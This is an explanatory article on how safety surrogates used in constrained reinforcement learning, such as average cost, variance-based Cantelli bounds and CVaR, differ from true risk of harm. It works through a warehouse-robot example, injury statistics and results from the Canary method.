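# Measuring the gap between a safety surrogate and true risk

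## What a safety surrogate is and how it can differ from true risk

In safety engineering, risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. Someone deciding whether a machine is safe enough to use wants to know its *true risk*, which is the probability of a particular harm, or its expected severity, in actual use. Engineers can rarely measure this while they are still designing the machine, so they optimise or measure a *safety surrogate*, which is something easier to compute, such as an average penalty in simulation or the share of dangerous requests that a chatbot refuses. The *gap* is the difference between the true risk and the risk inferred from the surrogate.

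Most published safety tests for AI systems report surrogates. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 of these tests and found that 79% rely mainly or only on pass–fail proportions, and only 36 distinguish levels of severity. They describe a "proxy-of-a-proxy" structure: designers first turn an abstract idea of safety into test prompts, then reduce the answers to a score. They point out that halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm.

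### A warehouse robot and its recorded cost

For example, a mobile robot might carry shelves through a warehouse where people also work. The harm is injury to a worker. The robot's software cannot log injuries, but it can log speed and distance, so it records a cost once a second. If a person is within two metres, the cost is the robot's speed above 0.5 metres per second; otherwise it is zero. Passing someone at 1.5 metres per second for three seconds adds 3 to the total.

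The numbers are invented, but real safety rules for such machines do use speed and distance. ISO/TS 15066, the technical specification for robots that share space with people, requires the distance between human and robot to stay above a "protective separation distance". *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) turns this rule into a speed limit that depends on the current distance, the person's approach speed, and the robot's braking and reaction time. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes cells in which a laser scanner monitors two zones around a robot arm. The arm stops when someone enters the inner zone, and its permitted speed increases linearly with distance across the outer zone. A linear rule was good enough there, and a safety assessor could follow it.

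A few terms from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, make the example precise. A *policy* is the rule by which the robot chooses its actions. It is written π(a | s), the probability of taking action a (a speed and a direction) in state s (the robot's position, its load, the people nearby). An *episode* is one complete run, here one working shift:

τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, s_T, a_T)

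The *cost return* is the total recorded cost of one episode:

C = Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)

Here c(sₜ, aₜ) is the cost logged at step t, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks the weight of later steps. A shift has an end, so γ can equal 1 and every second can count the same. The *violation probability* is the chance that the cost return exceeds a set limit ℓ, which for the robot will be 50:

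p = P(C > ℓ)

Researchers usually put these pieces together in a *constrained Markov decision process*, a model with states, actions, transition probabilities, a reward for doing the task and a separate cost for danger. The standard problem is to find the policy that solves

maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ ℓ

where R is the total reward, say for shelves delivered, and E denotes an average over episodes. The constraint concerns the average cost. Montenegro, Papini and colleagues (2024), in *Last-Iterate Global Convergence of Policy Gradients for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, call this the conventional formulation and warn that in safety-critical settings the expected cost may not be a reliable index of safe behaviour.

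The *occupancy measure* helps to show why. It gives how often a policy visits each state and action, with later steps discounted:

d_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

The expected cost return is the average cost over states and actions, weighted by the occupancy measure, divided by 1 − γ. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore have the same expected cost, but their violation probabilities can be very different. Suppose one robot tosses a coin at the start of each shift to decide whether to drive fast or slowly all day, while another tosses a coin every second. If speed made no difference to where the robots went or whom they met, both would, on average, drive fast for half the time they spent near people. The robot that tosses once per shift would have a high-cost shift about half the time. The other would have a middling cost on every shift, so it would almost never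 exceed a limit set somewhat above that level.

### Why anyone uses a surrogate

Robot-related injuries are rare. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) found 77 robot-related accidents in the US workplace safety regulator's severe injury reports for 2015–2022, of which mobile robots caused 23. *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,076 claims over twenty years in a system that insures about two thirds of the state's workers, and only 64 of those claims involved mobile robots. Such incidents can still be fatal. *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations*, from the CDC, the US public health agency, describes the death of a warehouse worker in an incident with a driverless forklift. But because injuries are rare, a company could run a robot for years without one and learn very little about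 whether its next design will be safer.

Observing harm also takes a lot of work. To find their claims, Suresh and colleagues searched a database by keyword and had three people read each of 2,399 candidate narratives. For more than half of the confirmed cases, they still could not tell from the narrative whether the robot had been in a cage. Their count is too low because some workers never file and many large employers insure themselves. They also lacked reliable employee numbers, so they could not calculate the rates needed to state true risk.

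Rare events also give a learning system's optimiser almost no signal. If a policy exceeds its cost limit in one episode out of 10,000 and is trained in batches of 1,000 episodes, about nine batches in ten contain no violation. In those batches, a yes-or-no record of violations doesn't show which way to change the policy. Tangri and Calliess (2026) show in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* that when the violation probability p is estimated from such a record of N episodes, the relative variance of the estimate (its variance divided by p²) scales as 1/(pN). Here that is 10, so the typical error is about three times the probability itself. The relative error would be even larger for injuries, which would be rarer than violations.

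In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) had the same problem when they trained a humanoid robot and a small drone. Their theory covers a direct constraint on the probability of leaving a safe region, but they found that the corresponding all-or-nothing signal "tends to stall learning". They instead trained on a smoothed cost that starts to rise as the robot nears the edge of the region from inside. The warehouse robot's cost similarly produces a number every second, including on the many days when nobody gets hurt.

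### Four parts of the gap

Let S be the exact value of the surrogate under test conditions T, and let Ŝ be the value that engineers estimate from their test data. Let b be the rule that converts a surrogate value into a risk figure, so that b(Ŝ) is the figure they report. Let H be the harm and D the conditions of deployment. Adding and subtracting the same three quantities gives

P_D(H) − b(Ŝ) = [P_D(H) − P_D(C > ℓ)] + [P_D(C > ℓ) − P_T(C > ℓ)] + [P_T(C > ℓ) − b(S)] + [b(S) − b(Ŝ)]

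This is an identity, so it holds without assumptions. Each bracket isolates one source of error in the reported figure and can be positive or negative.

Suppose the robot's surrogate is its average cost return. A simple conversion rule is b(S) = S/ℓ, because the probability that a non-negative quantity exceeds ℓ is at most its average divided by ℓ. The team measures an average of 0.5 and reports a risk of 0.5/50, or 1.0% per shift. In the table, the exact average is 0.65, the violation probability is 0.8% in testing and 2.0% in deployment, and 0.3% of shifts in deployment include an injury. These figures are also invented.

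| Part of the gap | Bracket | What causes it for the robot | Size (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification error | P_D(H) − P_D(C > ℓ) | Speed near people is not the same thing as injury | −1.7 |
| Distribution shift | P_D(C > ℓ) − P_T(C > ℓ) | The real warehouse is more crowded than the test hall | +1.2 |
| Statistic mismatch | P_T(C > ℓ) − b(S) | An average stands in for a probability | −0.5 |
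| Estimation error | b(S) − b(Ŝ) | The test covered a limited number of shifts | +0.3 |

The parts sum to −0.7 points, so the reported 1.0% overstates the true 0.3%. This errs on the side of caution, but only because large errors happen to cancel. A quieter warehouse or a different cost function would change one of these errors without changing the others.

**Specification error** is itself a difference of two probabilities. Shifts with both an injury and a violation drop out of the subtraction, which leaves

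P(H) − P(C > ℓ) = P(injury without violation) − P(violation without injury)

Violations that hurt nobody make the surrogate look pessimistic and can hide injuries that the cost does not capture. Suppose 0.3% of shifts have an injury, including 0.2% that have an injury but no violation. If engineers remove 90% of the violations, and with them 90% of the injuries that accompany violations, the violation probability falls by 90% but the true risk falls by only 30%, from 0.3% to 0.21%.

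The Ohio claims studied by Suresh and colleagues suggest that injuries the surrogate does not register are common. Contact with objects and equipment accounted for 57.9% of the claims. Another 20.6% came from overexertion and bodily reaction, which includes lifting robot components and repetitively loading parts, and 10.6% came from falls, slips and trips. In 18.8% of all claims the robot had no power at the time, so a cost based on excess speed would have been zero.

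The choice of H matters as much as the choice of cost. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025) describes Brad Greenwood, Gordon Burtch and Kiron Ravindran's comparison of robotic and traditional Amazon warehouses. The robotic sites had 40% fewer severe injuries (those that made people miss work) but 77% more non-severe ones, such as sprains and repetitive strain. Whether the robots look safer depends on which injuries count. Some workers reported targets two to three times higher than at the older sites, which a log of robot speed would not record. Sometimes the cost function is not given in advance. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) covers the case where a system has to learn both the cost and its threshold, so the recorded cost is itself a model of the real constraint and has its own errors.

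**Distribution shift** occurs when a robot is used under conditions that differ from those in its test. The rise in non-severe injuries at Amazon's robotic sites was sharpest around Prime Day and the winter holidays, so a trial in a quiet month would have missed the largest increases. The workers may also differ from those in the test. Of the 158 Ohio claims from the service sector, 114 came from temporary help agencies, mostly for workers placed in factories. Suresh and colleagues note that such workers are often unfamiliar with the workplace and lack sufficient safety training, so a test with experienced staff would not include them.

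*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) studies tests in which people try to provoke harmful output from a language model. It argues that harmless results, however many, put no upper limit on the risk in deployment without an assumption that links test conditions to deployment conditions. Suppose harm occurs only in certain situations, which almost never come up in the test and nearly always come up in use. A long run of harmless tests would then be expected, even though harm in deployment is close to certain.

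**Statistic mismatch** would remain even if the recorded cost measured harm perfectly and the test hall were a perfect copy of the warehouse. One robot might accumulate a cost of 0.65 on every shift, and another might accumulate nothing on 99 shifts and 65 on the hundredth. Both average 0.65, so the conversion rule assigns both a risk of 1.3%. However, the first robot never exceeds the limit of 50, while the second exceeds it on 1% of shifts. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) similarly notes that many algorithms constrain expected cost without guaranteeing, by themselves, that each run stays within safe states. Variance and conditional value-at-risk (CVaR, the average cost over the worst fraction of cases) give more information about bad shifts, but neither is the violation probability.

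**Estimation error** comes from finite data. With a violation probability of 0.8%, a test of 200 shifts has about a one-in-five chance of containing no violation. The remaining shifts average at most about 0.25, because shifts with violations contribute at least 0.4 of the overall average of 0.65. The team would then typically report 0.5% or less, below the actual 0.8%. The conversion rule is mathematically valid, but its guarantee holds for S, and the team has only the estimate Ŝ.

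*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) proposes a similar breakdown for language models as a working hypothesis. It attributes the gap to proxy misspecification, measurement variability, the amount of evidence, distribution shift and optimisation pressure. Optimisation has no separate bracket in the identity above, but it changes the policy, which can change every bracket at once.

### Bounding a term and estimating it

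*Bounding* a term means proving that it cannot exceed some value if certain assumptions hold. *Estimating* it means collecting data and reporting a value with a margin and a confidence level. An estimate also depends on assumptions, because its confidence interval rests on a theorem, typically one that assumes independent draws from the right population. A bound fails only if one of its assumptions is false, whereas an estimate can also fail because of an unlucky sample, and the confidence level determines how often to expect that.

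Statistic mismatch is a natural candidate for a bound because both quantities in the bracket concern the same recorded cost under the same conditions. Mestres and colleagues prove one for a cost that is slightly less than 1 for each unsafe step and slightly below zero for each safe one. They set the negative value so that, if the expected undiscounted total is at most zero, the robot leaves its safe region at some point in the episode with probability at most δ, a target chosen in advance. The proof uses the fact that the probability of at least one of several events is never more than the sum of their probabilities. The converse does not hold. If a robot leaves the safe region once and stays out for a hundred steps, the total cost includes all hundred steps, but the probability counts only one violation, so a policy can meet the probability target and still fail the cost constraint.

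Small departures from the theorem's conditions can greatly weaken its guarantee. Discounting often makes training work better in practice, and Mestres and colleagues work out how it affects the guarantee. Their humanoid makes 50 decisions a second in ten-second episodes, so each episode has 500 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, their formula gives a guaranteed limit on the risk of about 30δ, where δ is the target. A target of 1% therefore guarantees only that the risk is at most about 30%, unless the designer tightens the constraint.

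Bounding estimation error requires sampling theory. The same paper proves that, with high probability, the policy's constraint violation during training stays below the bias of the estimators plus a term that shrinks as the number of episodes grows. For a cost between −1 and 1, a sampling margin of 0.01 and a 1% chance of failure, the formula requires about 120,000 episodes before every policy update, and a companion condition on the gradients grows with the number of parameters in the policy. The chances of failure also add up over updates, so at 1% each, the guarantee would be meaningless after a hundred updates. Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not meet the condition on the number of episodes, that they lack tight figures for the bias, and that the robots were safer in practice than the loose guarantees imply. Tangri and Calliess also acknowledge that their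 worst-case bounds on violations during training leave out the error from estimating costs.

The other two terms are harder. One can bound distribution shift by assuming, for example, that no event is more than one percentage point more likely in deployment than in testing. Test data cannot confirm this assumption, so one has to defend it on other grounds or collect data from deployment. For specification error, no general theorem connects a surrogate such as logged speeds to a harm such as a sprained back. Estimating it requires injury records or labels from people who can recognise the harm, but injuries are rare and labels are expensive, which is why a surrogate was used in the first place.

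A proof about one term does not establish anything about the others, because its premises do not involve them. The theorem that links average cost to violation probability refers to C and T, so with the same robot, test hall and cost function, it remains true whether the deployed robot injures nobody or injures someone every day. More data of the same kind does not help either. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which deals with AI agents that modify themselves, notes that a precise interval around an invalid construct is no evidence about the capability the tester meant to measure, and that its own statistical result applies only to the declared distribution of inputs.

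Results about separate terms do combine by addition. If u₁ to u₄ are upper limits on the four brackets, then

P_D(H) ≤ b(Ŝ) + u₁ + u₂ + u₃ + u₄

The chances of error also add, so three limits that each hold with 95% confidence hold together with at least 85% confidence. If nobody has established a limit for one of the brackets, the only valid limit on the sum is the trivial one, a probability of 1.

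The evidence for each limit also has to be independent of the surrogate. *EvalSafetyGap* warns that when the supposed target reuses the proxy's test items or the same judge (an automated grader that labels outputs as harmful or not), correlated errors can make the two appear to agree. In the warehouse, if supervisors fill in an injury form only after the robot's software flags a fast pass, the strained backs never enter the records, and the estimated specification error is too low.

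## From average cost and variance to a probability of harm

Dividing the robot's average cost by the limit, as in the conversion rule above, is an application of Markov's inequality. If the cost return C is never negative and averages μ, then

P(C ≥ ℓ) ≤ μ/ℓ

The average cost μ is at least ℓ × P(C ≥ ℓ), because every episode that reaches the limit has a cost of at least ℓ and no episode has a negative cost.

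Suppose the warehouse robot moves to a busier hall. Its cost return now averages 50 per shift, and the company raises the limit to 100. By Markov's inequality, the probability of a violation is at most 50%. The average alone cannot justify a tighter bound, because the cost return might be 0 on half of the shifts and about 100 on the other half.

To guarantee a violation probability of at most ε in this way, a designer has to keep the average at or below εℓ, which is 2 for a target of 2% and a limit of 100. The standard constraint, E[C] ≤ ℓ, is far weaker. A robot that records 101 on 99 shifts and 1 on the hundredth averages exactly 100, so it satisfies the constraint while exceeding the limit on 99% of its shifts.

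Researchers still train agents with constraints of this kind. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) enforces one with a Lagrange multiplier, a weight on cost that rises when the average is over budget and falls when it is under. The method smooths these adjustments because the exact multiplier for a fixed policy jumps from zero to its maximum as the average crosses the budget. In six of 18 settings of HASARD, a benchmark in which agents see through a first-person camera, the agent earned more reward than the human baseline while keeping its average cost within a budget of 5 or 50, depending on the task. The average doesn't show how often single episodes exceeded the budget. With an average of 50, up to half of them could cost 100 or more.

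### Cantelli's inequality

The standard deviation σ, or its square, the variance, rules out many of these bad cases. If μ is below ℓ, Cantelli's inequality gives

P(C ≥ ℓ) ≤ σ² / (σ² + (ℓ − μ)²)

If the robot's cost return has a standard deviation of 7, the right-hand side is 49/(49 + 2,500), or about 1.9%.

*Sharp Inequalities of Bienaymé-Chebyshev and Gauß Type for Possibly Asymmetric Intervals* (2022) gives a short proof. Measure everything in standard deviations from the average, so that Z = (C − μ)/σ and v = (ℓ − μ)/σ, and consider the quantity

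q = ((1 + vZ) / (1 + v²))²

q is a square, so it is never negative, and it is at least 1 whenever Z ≥ v. Its average is therefore at least P(Z ≥ v). Since Z has mean 0 and variance 1, the average of (1 + vZ)² is 1 + v², so the average of q is 1/(1 + v²). Substituting for v gives the formula above.

*Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part I)* (Geng and Xie, 2019) describes the general method behind such proofs: replace the yes-or-no record of a violation with a function that is never smaller, then take the average. Cantelli's inequality is the tightest bound that a squared function can give. An exponential function gives the Chernoff bound, but computing it takes more than a mean and a variance.

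The proof also shows that the inequality becomes an equality only when q equals 1 in every episode that reaches the limit and 0 in every other, so Z can take only the values v and −1/v. For the robot, this means a cost of 49.02 on 98.1% of shifts and 100 on the remaining 1.9%. The average is 50 and the standard deviation is 7, as before. A cost of exactly 100 doesn't exceed the limit, but raising it by a tiny amount would barely change the other numbers. So no general bound based only on the mean and variance can be lower than Cantelli's.

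Variance can separate policies that have the same average. The two robots in the previous section both averaged 0.65, one steadily and the other through a cost of 65 on one shift in a hundred. Markov's inequality bounds the probability of reaching the limit of 50 used there at 1.3% for both robots, while Cantelli's bounds it at 0 for the steady robot and 1.7% for the other. Markov's bound is tighter for the second robot, as it always is when σ² is greater than μ(ℓ − μ). Both inequalities hold, so an engineer can use whichever gives the lower number.

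Assumptions about the shape of the distribution lower the limit further. If the cost return has a continuous distribution with a single peak, a related inequality multiplies Cantelli's limit by 4/9 in cases like this one, which gives about 0.85%. If the cost return has a normal distribution with the same mean and variance, the probability of exceeding 100 is about 5 in 10 trillion, which is about 40 billion times smaller than Cantelli's limit.

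The choice of inequality also determines how cautiously a robot has to drive. For a normal distribution, Geng and Xie's exact condition requires the average cost to be about 2.05 standard deviations below the limit for a 2% target. Cantelli's inequality requires √(1/ε − 1) standard deviations, which is 7 for the same target. The table shows the highest average cost that guarantees each target when the limit is 100 and the standard deviation is 7.

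| Target ε | Markov | Cantelli | Assumed normal distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 79 | 91.0 |
| 2% | 2 | 51 | 85.6 |
| 1% | 1 | 30.4 | 83.7 |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | none | 78.4 |

For the 0.1% target, Cantelli's inequality requires a margin of 221, so no robot with this limit and standard deviation could qualify.

### Variance as a penalty and as a constraint

Training can penalise variance by maximising E[R] − κ Var(C) for some fixed weight κ. This does not bound the violation probability, because enough extra reward can outweigh any increase in variance. Suppose κ is 0.01, and a faster policy delivers 40 more shelves per shift but raises the variance from 49 to 2,500. The penalty grows by only about 25, so the faster policy scores higher. If the average stays at 50, Cantelli's limit on the violation probability rises from 1.9% to 50%.

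A bound requires a threshold. Montenegro and colleagues include mean-variance among the risk measures that their algorithms can constrain, in the form

E[C] + κ Var(C) ≤ b

If b is below ℓ, Cantelli's inequality implies that every policy satisfying this constraint has a violation probability of at most 1/(1 + 4κ(ℓ − b)). With κ = 1, the robot's average cost plus variance is 50 + 49 = 99. Setting b to 99 admits the robot but guarantees only that the violation probability is at most 20%, because it also admits a policy with an average of 98 and a standard deviation of 1. To lower that guaranteed limit to 2%, the designer would have to reduce b to 87.75, which would exclude the robot even though its own Cantelli limit is 1.9%. Montenegro and colleagues also caution that their proof of convergence to the best policy applies to constraints on expected cost, but not to risk measures in general.

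Variance also includes harmless variation. Suppose a robot records a cost of 50 on every shift, and engineers find a change that reduces this to zero on half of the shifts without affecting the others. No shift has become more dangerous, but the standard deviation has risen from 0 to 25 and Cantelli's limit from 0 to 10%. A large enough variance penalty would make the optimiser reject the improvement.

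### Training under the Cantelli constraint

Tangri and Calliess avoid the mean-variance sum by using Cantelli's inequality itself as the constraint. Their method, Canary, starts from the requirement that the right-hand side of the inequality be at most ε. Rearranging gives

B = (1/ε − 1)σ² − (ℓ − μ)² ≤ 0, together with μ ≤ ℓ

For the robot and a 2% target, B is 49 × 49 − 2,500 = −99, so the robot passes. The condition on the mean is necessary because squaring the difference between the mean and the limit removes its sign. A robot with an average of 150 and the same standard deviation would also have B = −99, although it would exceed the limit on nearly every shift.

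The pair of conditions is a safe approximation, meaning that any policy that truly meets them has a violation probability of at most ε. But a policy can stay within that limit without meeting the conditions, so the optimiser may have to reject policies that are safe enough and have higher reward. The conditions are also stricter than the corresponding limit on CVaR.

To train with this constraint, the optimiser has to work out how each action affects the variance. Reinforcement learning usually handles quantities that are sums over steps, such as the cost return. The square of the cost return isn't a sum of separate step costs, because expanding it produces products of costs from different steps. Tangri and Calliess get around this with a running total. Let yₜ be the cost accumulated before step t. Without discounting, step t raises the square of the total by

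(yₜ + cₜ)² − yₜ² = cₜ² + 2yₜcₜ

The new per-step cost is the amount by which each step increases the square of the total cost so far. If three steps cost 1, 2 and 3, the new costs are 1, 8 and 27, which add up to 36, the square of the original total, 6.

The new cost depends on the running total, which the robot's ordinary state does not include, so Tangri and Calliess add the total and the current discount weight to the state. A robot trained this way can drive more carefully late in a shift that has already gone badly, because the same fast pass then adds more to the squared total.

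The expected sum of the new costs is E[C²], and the variance is E[C²] − μ². No per-step cost has μ² as its expected sum (μ² is the expected product of the cost returns of two independent episodes), so Canary approximates it by squaring its prediction of the mean. Canary then uses learned models of future reward, ordinary cost and the new cost to make predictions for the next policy.

The update extends Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), an earlier algorithm for limiting expected cost. Canary looks for the policy with the highest predicted reward among those close to the current one whose predicted B and μ are within their limits. If no nearby policy qualifies, it first reduces the predicted mean cost to within its limit, then reduces B.

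### How much one update can overshoot

The predictions can be wrong because they rely on the states that the old policy visits, and the new policy may visit others. Tangri and Calliess prove a worst-case limit on the resulting error. Let δ be the allowed distance between the two policies, measured by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how differently they choose actions). Let α be the largest expected change in future cost, over all states, from taking the new policy's next action instead of the old policy's. Let α̃ be the same quantity for the new per-step cost. Then

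μ_new ≤ ℓ + Kα

B_new ≤ K[(1/ε − 1)α̃ + 2ℓα + (2α/ε)(μ_old + α/(1 − γ))]

where K = √(2δ) γ/(1 − γ)² and γ is the discount factor for costs. (The second line assumes, as for the robot, that ℓ and μ_old are not negative.)

These limits are loose. With Tangri and Calliess's setting of δ = 0.01 and a discount factor γ of 0.99, K is about 1,400. If α were only 0.05, the mean could exceed its limit by 70. K grows without bound as γ approaches 1. Tangri and Calliess's reported experiments use γ = 1, so the theorem gives no finite limit for them.

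The theorem does not account for estimation error or the recovery steps that Canary takes when no nearby policy qualifies. Even for a normal update, it limits how far the new policy can miss the Cantelli constraint but does not guarantee that the violation probability stays below ε.

### Estimating the constraint from a batch of episodes

Tangri and Calliess argue that when the target is strict, the Cantelli constraint is easier to estimate than a CVaR constraint or an indicator constraint, which uses the yes-or-no record of violations directly. The first row of their comparison, for a batch of N episodes, is the indicator estimate's relative variance, described earlier.

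| Constraint | Episodes that contribute | Relative variance scales as |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Those over the limit, a fraction p | 1/(pN) |
| CVaR | The worst fraction ε | 1/(εN) |
| Cantelli | Those with any cost at all, a fraction f | 1/(fN) |

In a batch of 1,000 episodes with a violation probability of 1% and a target ε of 2%, about 10 episodes contribute to the indicator constraint and about 20 to the CVaR constraint. If the robot passes someone too fast at least once on nearly every shift, almost all 1,000 contribute to the Cantelli constraint. As the target becomes stricter, fewer episodes contribute to the indicator and CVaR constraints, but the number contributing to the Cantelli constraint stays the same. On one test task, the measured relative variance of the indicator and CVaR constraints rose as ε fell, while that of the Cantelli constraint stayed flat. The Cantelli constraint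 loses this advantage if costs are rare, for example if the software records a cost only when the robot touches someone.

The result describes how the error scales, but the error can still be large. It assumes that a few extreme episodes do not dominate the moments and that the policy is not too close to the boundary of the constraint. For example, in the two-point distribution, the robot's cost is 49.02 on most shifts and 100 on 1.9% of them, so it has about a 38% chance of completing a 50-shift test without a bad shift. If it does, the team would measure a standard deviation of zero and calculate a violation probability of zero.

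Canary's estimate of B also errs in the unsafe direction. Because it squares an estimated mean, the estimate is too low on average by σ²/(εN), an error that shrinks as the batch grows. For the robot, with 100 shifts and a 2% target, the average error is 24.5, so the estimate would average −123.5 when the true value is −99.

### Results on three simulated tasks

Tangri and Calliess tested Canary on three tasks with a target of 2%. In EcoAnt, a simulated walking robot has to move forward quickly on a limited battery, and the cost is the energy it uses. In PointGoal, an agent heads for a target while avoiding hazardous areas. In IcyLake, an agent crosses a four-by-four grid, and each visit to an icy tile adds 1 to the cost. The cost limits were 150, 100 and 5.5, respectively.

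They trained each method 30 times per task with different random seeds. The baselines were CPO with the indicator constraint, two methods that constrain CVaR (CPPO and CVaR-CPO), and PPO, a standard algorithm with no safety constraint. The table gives averages over the second half of training, when the policies were still changing.

| Method | EcoAnt violations | EcoAnt reward | PointGoal violations | PointGoal reward | IcyLake violations | IcyLake reward |
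|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 0.2% | 81 | 1.1% | 4.0 | 1.6% | 0.67 |
| CPO (indicator) | 3.0% | 203 | 6.0% | 12.1 | 4.1% | 0.96 |
| CPPO (CVaR) | 4.8% | 48 | 4.5% | 7.3 | 35.4% | 1.0 |
| CVaR-CPO | 3.8% | 123 | 1.5% | 6.4 | 2.0% | 0.93 |
| PPO (no constraint) | 69.4% | 1,321 | 51.2% | 69.0 | 30.8% | 1.0 |

Canary had the lowest violation probability on every task but usually earned considerably less reward. Its violation probability also fluctuated least during the second half of training. In a separate IcyLake experiment with 500 seeds and a range of targets, violation rates settled between a quarter and a half of the target.

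Canary kept the average violation probability below the 2% target in 82 of 90 runs. The other 8, four each in PointGoal and IcyLake, ended above it. CVaR-CPO did equally well in PointGoal, where 26 of 30 runs met the target, but only about half of its runs met it in IcyLake and none did in EcoAnt. Poor tuning does not explain CPPO's results. It was the only method whose settings Tangri and Calliess searched for, and all 12 combinations they tried in IcyLake produced violation rates between 32% and 37%.

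The comparison doesn't show how much of Canary's result comes from better estimation and how much from greater caution. All the constrained methods had the same 2% target, but the Cantelli constraint is stricter than a CVaR constraint at that target. Canary would therefore tend to choose safer policies even with perfect estimates. A more direct test would tighten CVaR-CPO's target until the two methods earned equal reward.

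Another result makes it harder to attribute Canary's safety to the mathematical guarantee. In EcoAnt and PointGoal, all 60 runs failed the Cantelli constraint, with an average B above zero, yet 56 met the 2% limit on violations. The median distance between the mean cost and the limit was 6.1 standard deviations in EcoAnt and 5.0 in PointGoal, short of the 7 that a 2% guarantee requires. At those distances, Cantelli's inequality guarantees only that the violation rates are at most about 2.6% and 3.8%, whereas the measured rates were 0.2% and 1.1%. The constraint pushed the policies in a safe direction, and they met the target because their cost distributions were milder than the worst case the inequality allows for. In IcyLake, however, 22 of the 30 runs satisfied the constraint.

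Those distributions still had much heavier tails than a normal distribution. At 6.1 and 5.0 standard deviations, a normal distribution gives violation probabilities on the order of one in a billion and one in ten million. The measured rates were about two million and 30,000 times higher, respectively. The figure of 5 in 10 trillion for the warehouse robot also assumes a normal distribution, even further from the mean, so a safety assessor should give it no weight without separate evidence about the tail.

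Once training ends, an engineer with a fast simulator may not need either figure, because they can count violations directly. Counting gives the optimiser a poor signal, but it works well for measuring a policy that no longer changes. If a finished policy exceeded the limit in 20 of 10,000 fresh, independent episodes, the estimated probability of a violation would be 0.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.12% to 0.31%. This is well below the 2.6% that Cantelli's inequality gives for the median EcoAnt run, and counting requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution.

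## From conditional value-at-risk to a probability of harm

Instead of inferring bad shifts from a mean and a variance, an engineer can put a limit on the bad shifts themselves. The *value-at-risk* (VaR) at level ε is the lowest cost that at most a fraction ε of episodes exceed:

VaR_ε(C) = min { v : P(C > v) ≤ ε }

Keeping VaR at or below ℓ is the same as keeping the violation probability at or below ε. For this reason, Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, call a VaR constraint a chance constraint. They point out that VaR gives no information about how large the costs beyond it are. CVaR does, because it is the average cost over the worst fraction ε of episodes. They compute it with a formula that Rockafellar and Uryasev published in 2000:

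CVaR_ε(C) = min over ν of { ν + E[(C − ν)₊] / ε }

Here (x)₊ is x when x is positive and zero otherwise, and ν is a trial threshold. VaR is always one of the best choices of ν. If ν equals VaR and exactly a fraction ε of episodes cost more than ν, then E[(C − ν)₊]/ε is their average excess over ν, and adding ν gives their average cost.

### Why a limit on CVaR limits the violation probability

Suppose CVaR_ε(C) ≤ ℓ. Then some ν satisfies

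E[(C − ν)₊] ≤ ε(ℓ − ν)

The left-hand side is never negative, so ν cannot be greater than ℓ. If ν is less than ℓ, every episode that exceeds ℓ has an excess over ν of more than ℓ − ν, and Markov's inequality gives

P(C > ℓ) ≤ E[(C − ν)₊] / (ℓ − ν) ≤ ε

If ν equals ℓ, the average excess over ℓ is zero, so the violation probability is zero too. Either way, a limit on CVaR is a safe approximation of the limit on the violation probability.

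The proof works for any ν that satisfies the inequality, not just the best one. Setting ν = 0 gives E[C] ≤ εℓ, the condition on average cost that we got from Markov's inequality in the previous section. CVaR improves on this condition by using the ν that makes the inequality easiest to satisfy, instead of fixing ν at zero.

Nemirovski and Shapiro's general method for building such approximations, which Geng and Xie restate, starts from a *generating function* φ. This is a convex function that is never negative, never decreases, equals 1 at zero and is greater than 1 to the right of zero. It is therefore at least 1 whenever an episode reaches the limit, so for any t > 0,

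P(C ≥ ℓ) ≤ E[φ((C − ℓ)/t)]

A policy is safe enough if it makes the right-hand side at most ε for some t. If we choose φ(z) = (1 + z)₊ and write ν for ℓ − t, this condition becomes the CVaR constraint.

The generating function (1 + z)₊ gives the constraint that rejects the fewest policies. Any generating function φ is convex, so it lies on or above its tangent at zero, which is 1 + az for some slope a. Since φ is also never negative, it is at least (1 + az)₊, which is the CVaR function with t rescaled. The same argument applies to the squared function behind Cantelli's inequality, so the Cantelli constraint is stricter than the CVaR constraint.

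Convexity also makes optimisation easier. If the cost is a convex function of the decision variables, so is the constraint, and standard solvers can find the best solution. The cost is not a convex function of a neural-network policy's parameters. Chow and colleagues prove only that their algorithms converge to locally optimal policies. The algorithms adjust ν alongside the policy and add the cost so far to the state.

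### A safe enough policy that CVaR rejects

A policy can keep the violation probability within tolerance and still fail the CVaR constraint. Suppose a robot has 100 equally likely shifts, of which 98 have a cost of 50, one has a cost of 90 and one has a cost of 120. If the cost limit is 100, the violation probability is 1%, which is within a tolerance of 2%. But the worst 2% of shifts have an average cost of (90 + 120)/2 = 105, so the policy fails the CVaR constraint.

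If the cost of the worst shift rises from 120 to 5,000, the violation probability stays at 1%, but CVaR rises to 2,545. The last three rows of the table show the lowest limit on the violation probability that each method can guarantee. For CVaR, this is the smallest ε at which CVaR is at most 100.

| | Worst shift costs 120 | Worst shift costs 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Violation probability | 1% | 1% |
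| Average cost | 51.1 | 99.9 |
| CVaR at 2% | 105 | 2,545 |
| Limit from Markov | 51.1% | 99.9% |
| Limit from Cantelli | 2.6% | almost 100% |
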